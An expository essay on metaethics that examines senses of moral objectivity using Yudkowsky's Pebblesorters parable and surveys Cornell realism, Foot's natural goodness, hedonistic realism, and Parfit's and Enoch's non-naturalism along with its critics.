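# Whether moral facts can be objective without reference to human minds

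## What it means for moral facts to be objective

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. One of its oldest disputes is about where moral standards come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* entry recounts how, in Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon treats justice as a convention that people set up to protect themselves from one another. Socrates replies that justice is an independent and eternal standard by which people can judge any convention.

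The modern dispute is similar. If "torture is wrong" is true, the fact that makes it true is a moral fact. Some philosophers think moral facts would be the same whatever anyone valued. Others think they depend on what human beings value, or would value under better conditions, and still others deny that moral facts exist.

An imaginary species helps to show what the parties disagree about. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, a parable about a people who care about nothing except building heaps of the correct size and scattering the incorrect ones. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. A leader named Biko once built a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and later generations needed centuries to conclude that he was wrong. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended after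 a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Yudkowsky never states the rule, and the Pebblesorters do not know it either, but readers worked it out: a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles. (91 is 7 × 13, and 1957 is 19 × 103.)

For the Pebblesorters, sorting is a terminal value, something an agent values for its own sake. They eat, mate and trade only in order to sort.

Suppose the Pebblesorters meet human beings, which does not happen in the parable. A human says that the right thing to do is to pull a drowning child out of the river. A Pebblesorter says that the right thing to do is to finish the heap of 13. They may agree on every physical fact about the river and on which numbers are prime. Whether either of them is wrong about what is right, and what would make them wrong, depends partly on what one requires of an objective fact, and people have at least five different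 requirements.

### Five senses of "objective"

A fact can be objective in the sense that it holds whatever anyone believes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry, Richard Joyce illustrates this with a diamond worth $1000. The diamond would consist of carbon even if everybody thought otherwise, but its value depends on belief, because it would be worth more if everybody thought it was.

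A fact is attitude-independent when it does not hold because some actual or idealised mind wants, approves of or values something. A fact can hold whatever anyone believes and still depend on what someone likes. For example, it may already be true that a certain child would hate a newly bred vegetable that nobody has tasted, and everyone, including the child, could guess wrongly about this. But the fact holds because of the child's dislikes, so it is not attitude-independent.

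In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch uses a joke to show that moral claims seem to be objective. A child says he is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the yuckiness is nothing more than his dislike. It isn't funny when someone says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would then have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch concludes that we talk about wrongness as if it were independent of what people think or feel about it. He acknowledges that this doesn't show that objective moral facts exist, since many religious claims pass the same test and atheism might still be true.

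His phrase "think or feel" also groups belief with feeling, though a moral fact could depend on one and not the other. If rightness were whatever people would approve of if they knew all the facts, a whole society could be mistaken in approving of slavery. Slavery would then be wrong even if that society believed it was right and currently approved of it. But its wrongness would still depend on what people would approve of if they knew all the facts.

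**The same for all agents.** Absolutism is the view that moral truth does not vary from one person or group to another. Relativism is the opposite view, but a relativist need not think that moral truth depends on anyone's attitudes. A building on the left for a driver heading north is on the right for a driver heading south, whatever anyone believes or values. Joyce gives a moral parallel in which someone holds that members of different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is. Such a person is a relativist about duty and also thinks that duties are independent of attitudes.

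Moral facts can also be objective while depending on minds. Jeroen Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, proposes that objectivity in ethics amounts to "standpoint-invariance". On his account, a moral judgement can hold from every evaluative standpoint because of the attitudes that make up those standpoints. Torturing people for fun might then be wrong for everyone, though its wrongness would still depend on what people value.

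Psychologists who study ordinary moral opinion have had trouble separating objectivity from absolutism, the view that the answer to a moral question is the same for everyone. They typically ask whether, when two people disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken, and they count "yes" as belief in objectivity. In a 2013 study by Wright and colleagues that Hopster describes, respondents treated the acceptability of first-trimester abortion as objective in only 15% of cases, against 60% to 85% for robbing a bank to pay for a holiday. Hopster infers that ordinary people's objectivism comes in degrees. Joyce, citing later work by Hopster, objects that many such studies measure belief in absolutism. That seems right, because a respondent who thinks that both parties could be correct has denied that the answer is the same for everyone but has not said whether it depends on attitudes.

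Whether all agents can know a fact is a separate question from whether the fact is independent of minds. At any given moment 450 million years ago, the number of living trilobites was either odd or even. Which it was does not depend on anyone's beliefs or values and is the same for everybody, but nobody will ever find out. The price of a diamond, by contrast, depends on people and is easy to discover. Joyce notes that independence and guaranteed knowledge are in tension, since everybody could be wrong about facts that do not depend on our mental activity.

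**Motivating for all agents.** Primality has the first four features but does not motivate all agents. The number 91 is composite whatever anyone believes or wants, it is composite for humans and Pebblesorters alike, and any mind that can do arithmetic can check it. But only a Pebblesorter would feel moved to scatter a heap of 91. Similarly, a clever machine could see that 8 is not prime and still build a heap of 8. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, the Pebblesorters are about to build intelligent machines, and most of them wrongly assume that a sufficiently clever one would never build such a heap because it would see at a glance that the heap is incorrect.

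Being moved by a fact also differs from having a reason to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Realism* (2005) reports a common reply to the idea that moral judgements must motivate: a person may be too depressed, weak-willed or evil to be moved by her sincere judgement that an act is valuable. If that is possible, her indifference does not show that she lacks a reason. It is much harder to say whether an agent like the Pebblesorter, who has no trace of the relevant concern and is neither depressed nor confused, has a reason to save the child.

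### Three ways in which moral facts involve minds

People often ask whether moral facts are objective by asking whether they are "mind-independent". The term causes trouble because nearly every moral theory refers to minds somewhere. Minds can enter a theory at three points.

Moral facts can be about minds and still be attitude-independent. Pain is a mental state, so the claim that causing pain is wrong is partly about minds. So is classical utilitarianism, which holds that people ought to produce as much happiness as they can. Psychology is also about minds, yet the frequency of phobias does not depend on whether anyone approves of it.

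A moral fact may also hold because of minds. Joyce sets out several versions of this idea with an imaginary judge called Mary. Perhaps a thing is good if and only if Mary approves of it, or if and only if she would approve of it in certain circumstances, or if and only if it merits her approval. "If and only if" means that goodness and approval go together, but not that either explains the other. Plato raised the same difficulty about the gods in the *Euthyphro*: if God commands all and only right acts, are they right because God commands them, or does God command them because they are right? A philosopher who thinks that approval explains goodness denies attitude-independence. Someone who thinks that goodness explains approval can accept attitude-independence and still agree that a perfect judge would approve of every good thing.

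Attempts to define objectivity exactly have been either too narrow or too broad. Elizabeth Tropman (2018, as reported by Joyce) proposes that a moral fact about a thing is objective if it does not depend only on some actual or hypothetical agent's attitude to the thing, or on that agent's belief or attitude about its having the moral property. Utilitarianism counts as objective on this definition, as it should, because an act's rightness also depends on how much happiness the alternatives would have produced. But the word "only" makes the definition too broad, since a theory on which an act is right when Mary approves of it and it takes place before noon would also count as objective.

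Terence Cuneo sets a stricter condition in *Moral Stance-Independence*. Roughly, a fact is stance-independent if it has a full metaphysical account that mentions no attitude, actual or counterfactual. This condition may be too strict for particular cases, since whether a killing was murder depends on what the killer intended. It fits general facts better, such as the fact that murder is wrong. In any case, Cuneo claims stance-independence only for a range of moral facts.

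*Mind independence versus mind nongroundedness* (2021), a paper in *Ethics*, draws a further distinction between the claim that no mind grounds moral standards and the claim that the standards hold independently of any mind. One might think, for instance, that the duty to keep promises would not exist in a universe without minds, and also that no mind's disapproval makes breaking them wrong.

Finally, minds may determine what a moral word means. This is the easiest of the three to mistake for dependence on minds, and a standard example from the philosophy of language shows why.

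### "Water", and words with a missing place

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. Suppose nobody on either planet can tell XYZ from H2O, as would have been the case several centuries ago. Do the two populations mean the same thing by "water"? In *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008), Yudkowsky describes two consistent answers. If "water" means whatever the local clear liquid turns out to be, the word has the same meaning on both planets but refers to a different substance on each. If it means H2O, the liquid that speakers on Earth had in front of them, then Twin Earth has no water.

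A rigid designator is a word that picks out the same thing in every possible situation we describe, including those in which people use the word differently. A word's reference-fixing determines which thing it stands for, and this is distinct from how the word describes that thing. People fixed the reference of "water" by drinking the stuff and pointing at it. If there had been no people, the word would not have existed, but the oceans would still have been full of water.

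The same could hold for "right". Human feelings and history may have settled which property the word stands for without being what makes any act right. Whether the word does work this way is a separate question, which we can probe with what Enoch calls the counterfactual test. If everyone had worn top hats, top hats would have been in fashion. If everyone had thought smoking harmless, it would still have caused cancer. Most people say that discrimination against women would not have been acceptable even if everyone had approved of it, so they use "wrong" more like "causes cancer" than like "in fashion".

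The test is limited because any standard can pass it if the word for that standard is used rigidly. Rigid use holds the standard fixed when we imagine opinions changing. If the Pebblesorters use their own word this way, they too can say that heaps of 91 would have been incorrect even if everyone had loved them.

Many disputes about relativity are about how many things must be specified before a claim is true or false. "Is prime" is a one-place predicate because only a number must be specified, while "is on the left" is a two-place predicate because it requires both a building and a direction of travel. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, an illustrator named Fred assumes that a monster from space will find human women attractive simply because they are attractive. He treats attractiveness as a one-place predicate, Attractive(person), when it is a two-place predicate, Attractive(admirer, person).

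A two-place predicate becomes a one-place predicate when its first place is filled, just as "plus" becomes the operation of adding 2 when it is given a 2. In Yudkowsky's example, if Fred fills the admirer's place, the result is a fixed function of figure, skin and clothing that could be written out without mentioning Fred. A woman scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, and Fred and the monster can agree about both scores.

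We can describe the meeting at the river in two ways. If "right" has a hidden place for a judge, the human and the Pebblesorter fill it differently, and each may be correct. If each party's word already stands for a one-place standard, then rescuing the child meets one standard, finishing the heap meets the other, and neither standard refers to the people who use it. (Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted to label the human standard "h-right", a term he rejected.) Grammar alone does not determine whether one standard has a better claim to the word.

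### Which positions accept which senses

Moral naturalism is the view that moral facts exist and are natural facts, which can be studied empirically. Non-naturalism also holds that moral facts exist, but as further facts beyond those of natural science. Relativism holds that the truth of a moral claim is relative to a person or group. Error theory holds that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that all of them fail, much as an atheist believes that claims about what God wants fail.

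None of these labels settles every question about objectivity. For example, someone who identifies goodness with whatever he happens to approve of is a naturalist, since approval is a natural phenomenon, but he rejects attitude-independence. The table therefore separates naturalist theories that accept attitude-independence from theories that base moral facts on idealised preferences, which are what an agent would want after improvements such as full information and clear reasoning.

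| Position | True whatever anyone believes | True whatever anyone values | Same for all agents | Knowable by all agents | Motivating for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalism | Yes | Yes | Usually | Disputed | Disputed |
| Naturalism with attitude-independence | Yes | Yes | Usually | In principle, by enquiry | Usually not |
| Preferences of a single ideal judge | Yes | No | Yes | In principle | No |
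| Preferences of each agent's own ideal self | Yes | No | Only if the ideal selves agree | In principle | More plausibly, but not guaranteed |
| Relativism | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | No | Not ruled out | Depends on the version |

Error theory has no row because it holds that no moral claim is true, although error theorists such as John Mackie think that moral claims purport to describe objective demands. Non-cognitivism has no row either, because it takes moral judgements to express attitudes or commands rather than beliefs. Yudkowsky's own view, that "right" stands for one fixed computation, comes closest to the pattern of primality. According to the summary on LessWrong, the forum where his essays on the subject appear, moral claims can be true or false, but not every possible mind would find the true ones compelling.

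## Moral facts as natural facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes

Some naturalists think that an act can be good without anyone's approval, even an ideal judge's. They think we learn what is good much as we learn about diseases or animals. Richard Boyd identified goodness with the satisfaction of human needs that support one another. Philippa Foot compared a good person to an oak with sound roots. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette identified goodness with a quality that all pleasant experiences share.

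Philosophers disagree about what makes a fact natural. Ridge (2025), in *Moral Non-Naturalism*, suggests that this may be as controversial as whether naturalism or non-naturalism is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* entry reports one proposal, that natural properties are the ones with causal or explanatory power. A naturalist who accepts this criterion has to show that goodness makes some difference to what happens.

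### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness could not be a natural property at all. One of his targets was Herbert Spencer, who, as Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, recounts, equated "better" with "more evolved". Anyone who wonders whether a bachelor is an unmarried man has failed to understand the word "bachelor". But people who understand "pleasant" and "good" perfectly well can still wonder whether what is pleasant is good. Christopher Freiman lays out the reasoning in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, and it runs roughly as follows:

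1. If "good" meant "pleasant", every competent speaker would regard the question "Is pleasantness goodness?" as closed.
2. Competent speakers regard it as open, and they would say the same about any other natural property.
3. So no definition of "good" in natural terms is true by meaning alone.
4. If there is no such definition, goodness is not identical with any natural property.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

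Naturalists usually reject step 4. Before modern chemistry, people who understood the word "water" could have wondered whether water was a compound of two gases. The question was open to them even though water was H2O. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, and it may take an experiment to find this out. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, says that Moore wrongly assumed that properties can be identical only if the words for them are synonymous.

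This reply removes an obstacle, but it gives no reason to think that goodness is pleasure or any other particular property. A moral naturalist needs evidence about goodness comparable to the evidence chemists had about water, and also needs to explain how "good" came to refer to a property whose nature its users did not know.

### Goodness as a cluster, like health

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) offers an explanation of both. Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon taught at Cornell University, so philosophers call their view, which David Brink also defended, Cornell realism.

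Boyd begins with the idea that a word refers, roughly, to the property that regulates its use. This means that causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. These processes include methods for recognising easy cases, passing on true beliefs, and deferring to experts. They can work even when people make large mistakes. Boyd points out that Newtonians were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

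To explain what kind of property goodness might be, Boyd uses the example of health. A chemical formula sets strict conditions for being water, but Boyd thinks that many other properties, including health, have a looser structure. Suppose that a healthy person has a steady temperature, good circulation, a normal appetite and resistance to infection. These features tend to occur together because some of them promote the others and underlying bodily mechanisms maintain them all. Boyd calls this homeostasis, the biological term for how a body keeps itself stable. The combination also has important effects, so a single word for it is useful.

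We need medical research, not reflection on the word "healthy", to learn exactly which features belong on the list, and the findings are sometimes surprising. Some people have most of the features but not all. Medicine can settle some of these cases, but in others there is no fact about whether the person is healthy, even given complete information. We could stipulate an answer, but making the word more precise this way would make it less useful in explanations.

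Boyd says the same about biological species. The members of a species share their features imperfectly, and interbreeding helps keep those features occurring together. New species descend from old ones, so there must be intermediate populations that do not clearly belong to either. Insisting on a sharp boundary would obscure the variation that makes evolution possible.

Boyd proposes that goodness has this same structure. Human beings need food and medical care, and probably also love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and recreation. Satisfying one need in moderation tends to help satisfy the others, and satisfying one person's needs tends to help other people satisfy theirs. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help sustain this mutual support. An act, a policy or a character trait is good to the extent that it fosters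 these goods or the mechanisms that unify them. Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car, where economy, comfort and durability can conflict but a good engineer finds ways to have more of each.

If this is what goodness is, people learn about it partly from history. Boyd thinks, for example, that nobody could have understood what democracy contributes before the first limited democracies existed, and that the example of those democracies helped people see how peculiar slavery was. The facts people discovered were about needs rather than wishes, and a need, such as a child's need for affection, exists whether or not anyone approves of it.

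One might object that most people have believed that goodness is whatever God wills, which would make their moral beliefs badly wrong on Boyd's view. Boyd replies that nearly all biologists before Darwin thought God had designed each organism, yet they accumulated most of the anatomy that Darwin relied on. Similarly, he argues that the doctrine of the divine right of kings was able to serve the interests of kings and aristocrats only because talk of rights had some connection, in other contexts, with what ordinary people needed.

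A more serious difficulty concerns the comparison with science. We let chemists tell us what water is, but Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues in *Good on Twin Earth* that we do not defer to scientists about what is good or just, and do not think we should. We change our views about justice when we change our moral theory, and psychology matters only as far as that theory makes it relevant. Boyd could reply that moral theory is a kind of social science, since he thinks both use the same methods. But suppose psychologists discovered a tight cluster of human needs that included a need to dominate outsiders. Most of us would ask whether satisfying that need was good, and it is hard to see how any further fact about the clustering could answer that question.

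The account also has trouble with Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment in which a different property regulates how speakers use their word for "good". Berit Brogaard and Michael Slote report in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) that Cornell realists have struggled to make sense of genuine moral disagreement, and that Brink has responded with a different account of causal regulation.

Boyd acknowledges that his view could turn out to be false if human goods do not fit together well enough. There might be two stable ways for a society to balance them, each neglecting some needs to an extent we would find unacceptable, and no reform could combine the two. Moral terms would then be ambiguous between the two arrangements, and people who thought they disagreed might be describing different ones. Each community's moral teaching would also help determine which needs its members felt most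 strongly. Boyd regards that as ordinary causal dependence, like the effect of training on what an athlete needs to eat, so each community could still be wrong about its own arrangement. Whether the goods fit together is an empirical question, and Boyd calls his own answer optimistic.

Boyd also accepts that some nonhuman minds could understand all the facts about goodness and be indifferent to them. A Pebblesorter could therefore know that rescuing the child is good and still go on sorting pebbles. He thinks that human indifference usually involves a failure of understanding as well, because people rely on sympathy both to notice how others are faring and to care about it.

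If humans had never existed, no human needs would be satisfied or frustrated, but it would still be true that feeding hungry people would be good if there were any. Boyd's definition mentions only human needs, however, so it leaves open whether an injured deer's suffering would be bad in that world. He could extend the cluster to other animals, but he would then have to show that their needs and ours support one another, which is doubtful because the needs of predators conflict with those of their prey.

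### Whether moral facts explain anything

Boyd's theory requires goodness to have effects, since a property without effects could not regulate anyone's use of a word. In 1977, the philosopher Gilbert Harman had questioned whether goodness has effects, using two examples. In the first, you turn a corner, see some young hoodlums set fire to a cat, and immediately think that what they are doing is wrong. In the second, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Pomona College's teaching notes on Harman point out that both observers rely on theories they already hold, so this reliance does not distinguish the two cases.

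Harman argues that we explain the two thoughts differently. To explain the physicist's thought, we suppose that there really was a proton, which caused the trail. To explain yours, we need only suppose that you saw a burning cat and believe that cruelty to animals is wrong, not that burning the cat actually was wrong.

Sturgeon replied by asking whether you would still have thought the act wrong if it had not been wrong. Acts do not differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. For the hoodlums' act to have been innocent, they would have had to do something else, such as pour water on the cat to cool it, and then you would not have thought it wrong. Harman may ask us to imagine the same burning without the wrongness, but that is impossible if ordinary moral beliefs are roughly true. Assuming that they are is like the assumption Harman allows the physicist, that ordinary physics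 is roughly true.

Sturgeon also gave examples in which moral facts seem to explain events other than moral judgements. Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and a regime's injustice may help to explain a revolution. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare essay (2015), he also suggested that opposition to slavery grew in the United States before the Civil War because slavery there was worse than at other times and places. One good example would be enough to refute Harman's thesis, which, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's 2009 handout on Sturgeon's "Moral Explanations", implies that no moral fact helps to explain any observation.

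Harman can answer that the non-moral facts fully explain the revolt, since the regime seized land and rigged the courts, and those acts were enough to cause it. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes counter with the example of a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but that does not show that its redness was irrelevant. If the pigeon pecks at every shade of red, the dot's redness is arguably the better explanation. Injustice may explain revolts in the same way. One regime seizes land, another imprisons people without trial, and both provoke revolt because people will put up with only so much injustice.

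That defends the relevance of whatever the two regimes have in common, but leaves open whether the common factor is injustice itself or, say, a level of deprivation that people resent. Millum argues in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations* that a biological account of what morality is for could identify a natural kind that does the explaining, but that knowing this kind would not tell us what is good. Sturgeon can still answer Harman that if wrongness is identical with some natural property that has effects, then wrongness has effects, and Harman cannot deny this without first denying the identity. But Sturgeon's explanations do not establish the identity for someone who doubts it.

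According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman said there was empirical evidence for relational moral facts, which he thought people had made, although he is often cited as a sceptic about moral facts. His challenge is to those who think moral facts exist independently of us. One might reject his assumption that evidence for a fact must be something the fact explains. For example, if Smith stays in the sun too long today, that is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunburn does not explain what he does today.

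### Being good as a member of one's species

Foot, a British philosopher, starts from living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She borrows from Michael Thompson the idea that sentences such as "Cats have four legs" and "Rabbits are herbivores", which she calls Aristotelian categoricals, have an unusual logic. "Cats have four legs" remains true although some cats have three. Such a sentence describes a life form, or how a species lives in its normal habitat, rather than an average, and it need not be true of even most members of the species.

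If cats have four legs and this cat has three, the cat is defective in that respect. General statements about a species, such as "cats have four legs", are called categoricals, and the ones that matter for evaluation concern how the species feeds, grows, defends itself and reproduces. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so shallow roots would be a defect in an oak even if gardeners preferred them. As Levy (2009) summarises the theory, this sort of goodness depends on how a living thing, or one of its parts or activities, relates to the life form of its species.

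Foot thinks that moral evaluation has the same structure. Human beings need to rely on one another to live well, and they do this partly by making and keeping promises. A person who breaks promises whenever it suits him therefore has something wrong with him, like a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt. This does not depend on what he wants, whether his neighbours approve, or what an improved version of anyone would want.

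The standard is nevertheless relative to human beings. We can write it as a two-place predicate, Good(life form, individual), where the first place is filled by the individual's own species, whatever the judge's species. A Pebblesorter who understood human life could tell that a human promise-breaker was defective, and a human could tell that a Pebblesorter who left a correct heap half built was defective, if building heaps is how Pebblesorters live. They would have nothing to disagree about. On this view, no single standard applies to all agents, but the standard for each is independent of anyone's attitudes.

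When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to breed again sooner. If a species of intelligent lions still lived this way and flourished, Foot's method seems to have the awkward implication that a male who spared the cubs would be defective, and that killing them would be a natural good in him. The same problem could arise for humans if hostility to outsiders turned out to be part of the human way of life.

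Foot can reply that human flourishing is more than survival and reproduction, and that when we call someone a good person we are evaluating their rational will, not their eyesight or memory. Intelligent lions would also have a rational will, so we could ask whether they had good reason to kill the cubs. But this reply moves the problem to rationality. If practical reason condemns cruelty in every species, the life form explains little about why cruelty is wrong. If what counts as a good reason varies with the life form, the lions may have good reason to kill the cubs. Levy concludes that the theory may explain some kind of goodness but cannot support practical rationality or a more or less traditional set of virtues.

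According to Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command*, Hare doubts that there is a definite answer to how common a trait should be within a species, because whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances. For example, a population of wolves might permanently include a few that eat without hunting. Hare thinks Foot's categoricals suit an older view that each species has a fixed essence. Boyd's looser account of species would avoid that assumption, but it would also leave some questions about defect unanswered.

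Defenders can accept some of Foot's claims without accepting all of them. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, separates a logical, a local and a substantive layer in her theory, each depending on the one before, and he thinks critics generally confuse them. Someone could agree that we judge living things by their life form and still doubt that the human life form supports justice and kindness. The lions are a much bigger problem for the claim about justice and kindness than for the claim about how we judge living things.

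If there had been no human beings, wolves could still have been lame and oaks could still have had rotten roots. Natural goodness and defect would have existed wherever there was life. Nothing would have had the specifically human virtues, but any other rational species would have had virtues of its own.

### Pleasure and pain

For realists about pleasure, value depends on minds only in that pleasure is something minds undergo. Rawlette (2008), in *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, argues that all positive experiences share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as "goodness", and that negative experiences share a corresponding badness. She means that the goodness is the feeling itself, not a further property that the feeling informs us of. She therefore prefers to call moral facts independent of judgement rather than "mind-independent", since on her view there would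 be no value without experience. But someone who disapproves of his own pleasure, perhaps because he thinks that sex is shameful, does not make it bad by disapproving of it.

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu defends a similar view by comparing pleasure with brightness. The experience of seeing a lemon is bright, and anyone who denied this would be mistaken. He thinks pleasure is good in the same way, and that we can tell this by introspection.

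Sinhababu's argument starts from how much people disagree about morality. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Wherever people disagree about an objective matter, somebody is wrong. If moral error is that widespread, he argues, we should give up every moral belief that does not come from an unusually reliable process. He thinks the only such process is introspection of what our experiences are like, and that the only moral belief it initially supports is that pleasure is good and displeasure bad.

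The crucial question is whether introspection reveals goodness or only pleasure. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares experiencing pleasure with seeing a tomato. Someone looking at a tomato may be wrong about the tomato but can hardly be wrong that he is having a red experience, and hedonists want to say that they encounter the value of pleasure just as directly. Carlsmith objects that if value is something beyond pleasure, direct acquaintance with pleasure gives us no access to it. Sinhababu avoids this objection by identifying value with pleasure, as chemists identify water with H2O. But he acknowledges that even when two things are identical, a person can know that one is present without being in a position to know that the other is. People knew there was water in the well long before they could have known there was H2O in it. So introspection could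 be perfectly reliable about how pleasure feels without revealing whether that feeling is moral goodness.

To fill this gap he needs an account of moral concepts, and Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, gives one in the form of a deductive argument:

1. A thing is good if and only if it should please every possible moral perceiver.
2. A thing should please someone if and only if it makes that person's pleasure accurate, because feelings such as hope and delight represent the world and ought to do so correctly.
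3. The only thing that makes everyone's pleasure accurate is pleasure, because a feeling represents accurately by resembling its object, as a portrait does, or as your sadness does when you empathise with a sad friend.

It follows that a thing is good if and only if it is pleasure. The argument also leaves Moore's question open. "Famine is good" is a coherent falsehood, like "Gandhi lived in Finland", and competent speakers can debate it. Rawlette, by his account, more directly rejects Moore's argument and treats the identity as true by meaning. Although the first premise mentions being pleased, a thing's goodness does not come from anyone actually being pleased by it. If aliens delight in famine, their delight is inaccurate, and they are wrong in the same sense that we would be.

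The third premise is the hardest to accept. A portrait can resemble its subject, but we do not usually think that hope is accurate because hope and its object feel alike. Sinhababu defends the premise largely by elimination. He finds that other natural standards of accuracy, such as what usually causes a feeling or what one's culture approves of, give different answers for different perceivers. This supports the premise only if a universal standard exists. He grants that error theory, according to which there is none, is conceptually coherent, so an error theorist could accept the elimination and conclude that no feeling is universally accurate.

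In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) raises a different problem for the view that only pleasure and pain matter. He argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for it. If he is right, we could wrong someone who was incapable of pleasure or pain. This would not refute Rawlette's claim that pleasure is good, but the claim would no longer cover all of morality.

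Realism about pleasure has the clearest implications for a world without human beings. Such a world contains value if any creature in it feels pleasure or pain, so the injured deer's pain is bad there, and a Pebblesorter's enjoyment of a finished heap is good even though the heap is not. A universe of only rock and gas contains no value. Sinhababu imagines future botanists giving plants whatever produces pleasure in the human brain, and astronauts covering lifeless planets with these plants. He thinks everyone should hope for this, including those who would find it absurd.

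## Moral truths binding on every rational agent, and the view that there are none

Boyd accepted that a Pebblesorter could know every fact about goodness and keep sorting pebbles. Many philosophers think a theory with this result leaves out morality's authority. In their view, an agent who understood that the child was drowning and saw no reason to help would be making a mistake, even if helping served none of its aims.

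Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains this authority by contrasting morality with chess. The rules of chess bind you only if you have a good enough reason to play, and they stop binding you when you quit, but nobody can escape the duty not to torture people by opting out of morality. A requirement is categorical if it gives an agent a reason to act regardless of what she wants.

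Non-naturalists and Kantian constructivists both think that moral requirements are categorical, though they disagree about where their authority comes from. Error theorists agree that moral requirements would have to be categorical, but conclude that there are none.

### Truths about reasons

The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended non-naturalism in *On What Matters* (2011), partly with the example of a hotel fire. You are terrified of heights, but you will die unless you jump into the canal below. You believe that jumping would best fulfil your informed desires and that you ought to jump. A naturalist might claim that both beliefs are about the same fact, as beliefs about water and beliefs about H2O are. Parfit thought that one was about your psychology and the effects of jumping, and the other about what you have reason to do. He thought these facts were too different in kind to be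 identical, just as a river could not turn out to be a sonnet. He also thought that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, even someone who has reflected carefully and doesn't want to avoid it.

Enoch (2013), in *Taking morality seriously*, calls his version of non-naturalism Robust Realism. He regards some truths as irreducibly normative, such as that people ought to care how their own lives will go and that nobody ought to humiliate anyone else. He thinks we discover such truths rather than create them. Parfit agreed but, unlike Enoch, denied that these truths add anything to what exists.

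The philosopher Richard Chappell defended a similar view on LessWrong in 2011. He wrote that when we make moral judgements we are trying to conform to a standard outside ourselves. On his view, even if two agents knew everything about their own and each other's desires, one of them could still be wrong about what it had reason to want. He was not predicting that all intelligent minds would come to agree.

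### Whether deliberation needs such truths

Harman had argued that we have no need of moral facts to explain what we observe. Enoch is willing to do without such explanations. He argues that we need normative truths for deciding what to do, and that this need justifies belief in them. In outline:

1. If we cannot rationally give up a project, and the project requires a certain belief, we are justified in holding that belief.
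2. We cannot rationally give up deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberation requires the belief that there are irreducibly normative truths.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

The first premise comes from a comparison with mathematics in Enoch's *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007). W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam had argued that we should believe in numbers because physicists cannot state their best theories without them. Enoch asks why the needs of explanation should count in favour of a belief at all. We can check a DNA paternity test against other evidence, but we cannot check memory, or inference to the best explanation, without relying on such methods again. Enoch suggests that we may trust these methods because we need them for projects we cannot rationally abandon. If so, deliberation should have the same standing as explanation.

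McPherson and Plunkett (2014) explain in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* that a project requires something, in Enoch's sense, if removing it would undermine or weaken our reasons for engaging in the project. Scientists need sleep, but sleep only makes their work possible, so the success of science does not provide this kind of argument for any claim about sleep.

For the third premise, Enoch considers someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. It seems to her that there is a better answer and that she is trying to find it, whereas she might pick arbitrarily among identical boxes of cereal. She cannot settle this just by noticing which career she wants more, because she can ask whether that desire is a good guide.

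Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, argues that a person can choose a career without irreducibly normative truths. She wants work that suits her talents, pays enough to live on and does some good, and she can choose well or badly by those standards. Lenman contrasts two people who turn on a radio. One has a bare impulse to turn on radios, which really is arbitrary. The other, Albert, loves Bach's Mass in B minor, has a free hour, and values this kind of enjoyment as part of the life he hopes to lead. Albert can criticise each of his desires in the light of all the others. Lenman calls this activity "schmeliberation" and says it feels exactly like deliberation. Lenman thinks that if Enoch lost his belief in robust normative truths, he would still care about his family and friends and keep making decisions.

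Enoch can answer that Albert's desires as a whole are still arbitrary, because he just happens to have them. But Enoch also recognises that if deliberation involves looking for truths that do not depend on any desire, it is less clear that we cannot rationally give it up. We cannot give up schmeliberation, which is only weighing options against what we care about, but it does not seem to need those truths. A Pebblesorter could schmeliberate about whether to add to a heap of 11 or start a new one. So if schmeliberation is all that we cannot do without, the fact that humans and Pebblesorters both deliberate gives us no reason to think that a single standard applies to both.

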